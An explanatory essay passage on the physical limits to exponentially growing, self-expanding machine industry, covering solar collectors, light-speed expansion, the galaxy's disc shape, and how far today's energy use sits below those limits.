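To use the Sun's whole output, machines would have to surround it with collectors, probably made from dismantled planets or asteroids. After that they could grow only by reaching other stars, and nothing can travel faster than light. In a time t, machines that started from one place could reach at most the volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

where c is the speed of light. If stars are spread evenly, the energy within reach grows no faster than the cube of time. Each doubling then requires t to increase by 26%, the cube root of 2 being 1.26. Machines that had been expanding for 100 years would need another 26 to double their reach, and after 10,000 years they would need another 2,600. Every exponential eventually outgrows a cube, so no exponential growth in energy use can last.

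Even at the speed of light, machines starting from the Sun would take roughly 25,000 years to reach the galaxy's centre. By contrast, if the number of stars they used could double every year, starting from one, they would use all of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars within 38 years. The galaxy's shape would slow growth further, because its stars lie in a fairly thin disc. Once the expansion had filled the disc's thickness, the number of stars reached would grow more like the square of time than the cube.

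These limits are about as certain as anything in science. They follow from the conservation of energy, the speed of light and the way hot objects radiate, so they apply to any design, however intelligent the designer. More efficient machines could do more with each joule, but they could not use more energy than they collect.

These limits are also far above today's energy use. The first, at 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, allows energy use to grow about 60-fold. If robots built a second industrial economy as large as today's, its waste heat would equal less than 0.02% of absorbed sunlight. A self-expanding industry that started with one gigawatt, about the power of the largest AI data centres, would double more than 14 times before it used as much energy as humanity does now. Only obstacles less certain than the laws of physics, such as a shortage of gearboxes or a government's refusal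 to let it build, could stop it in that time.
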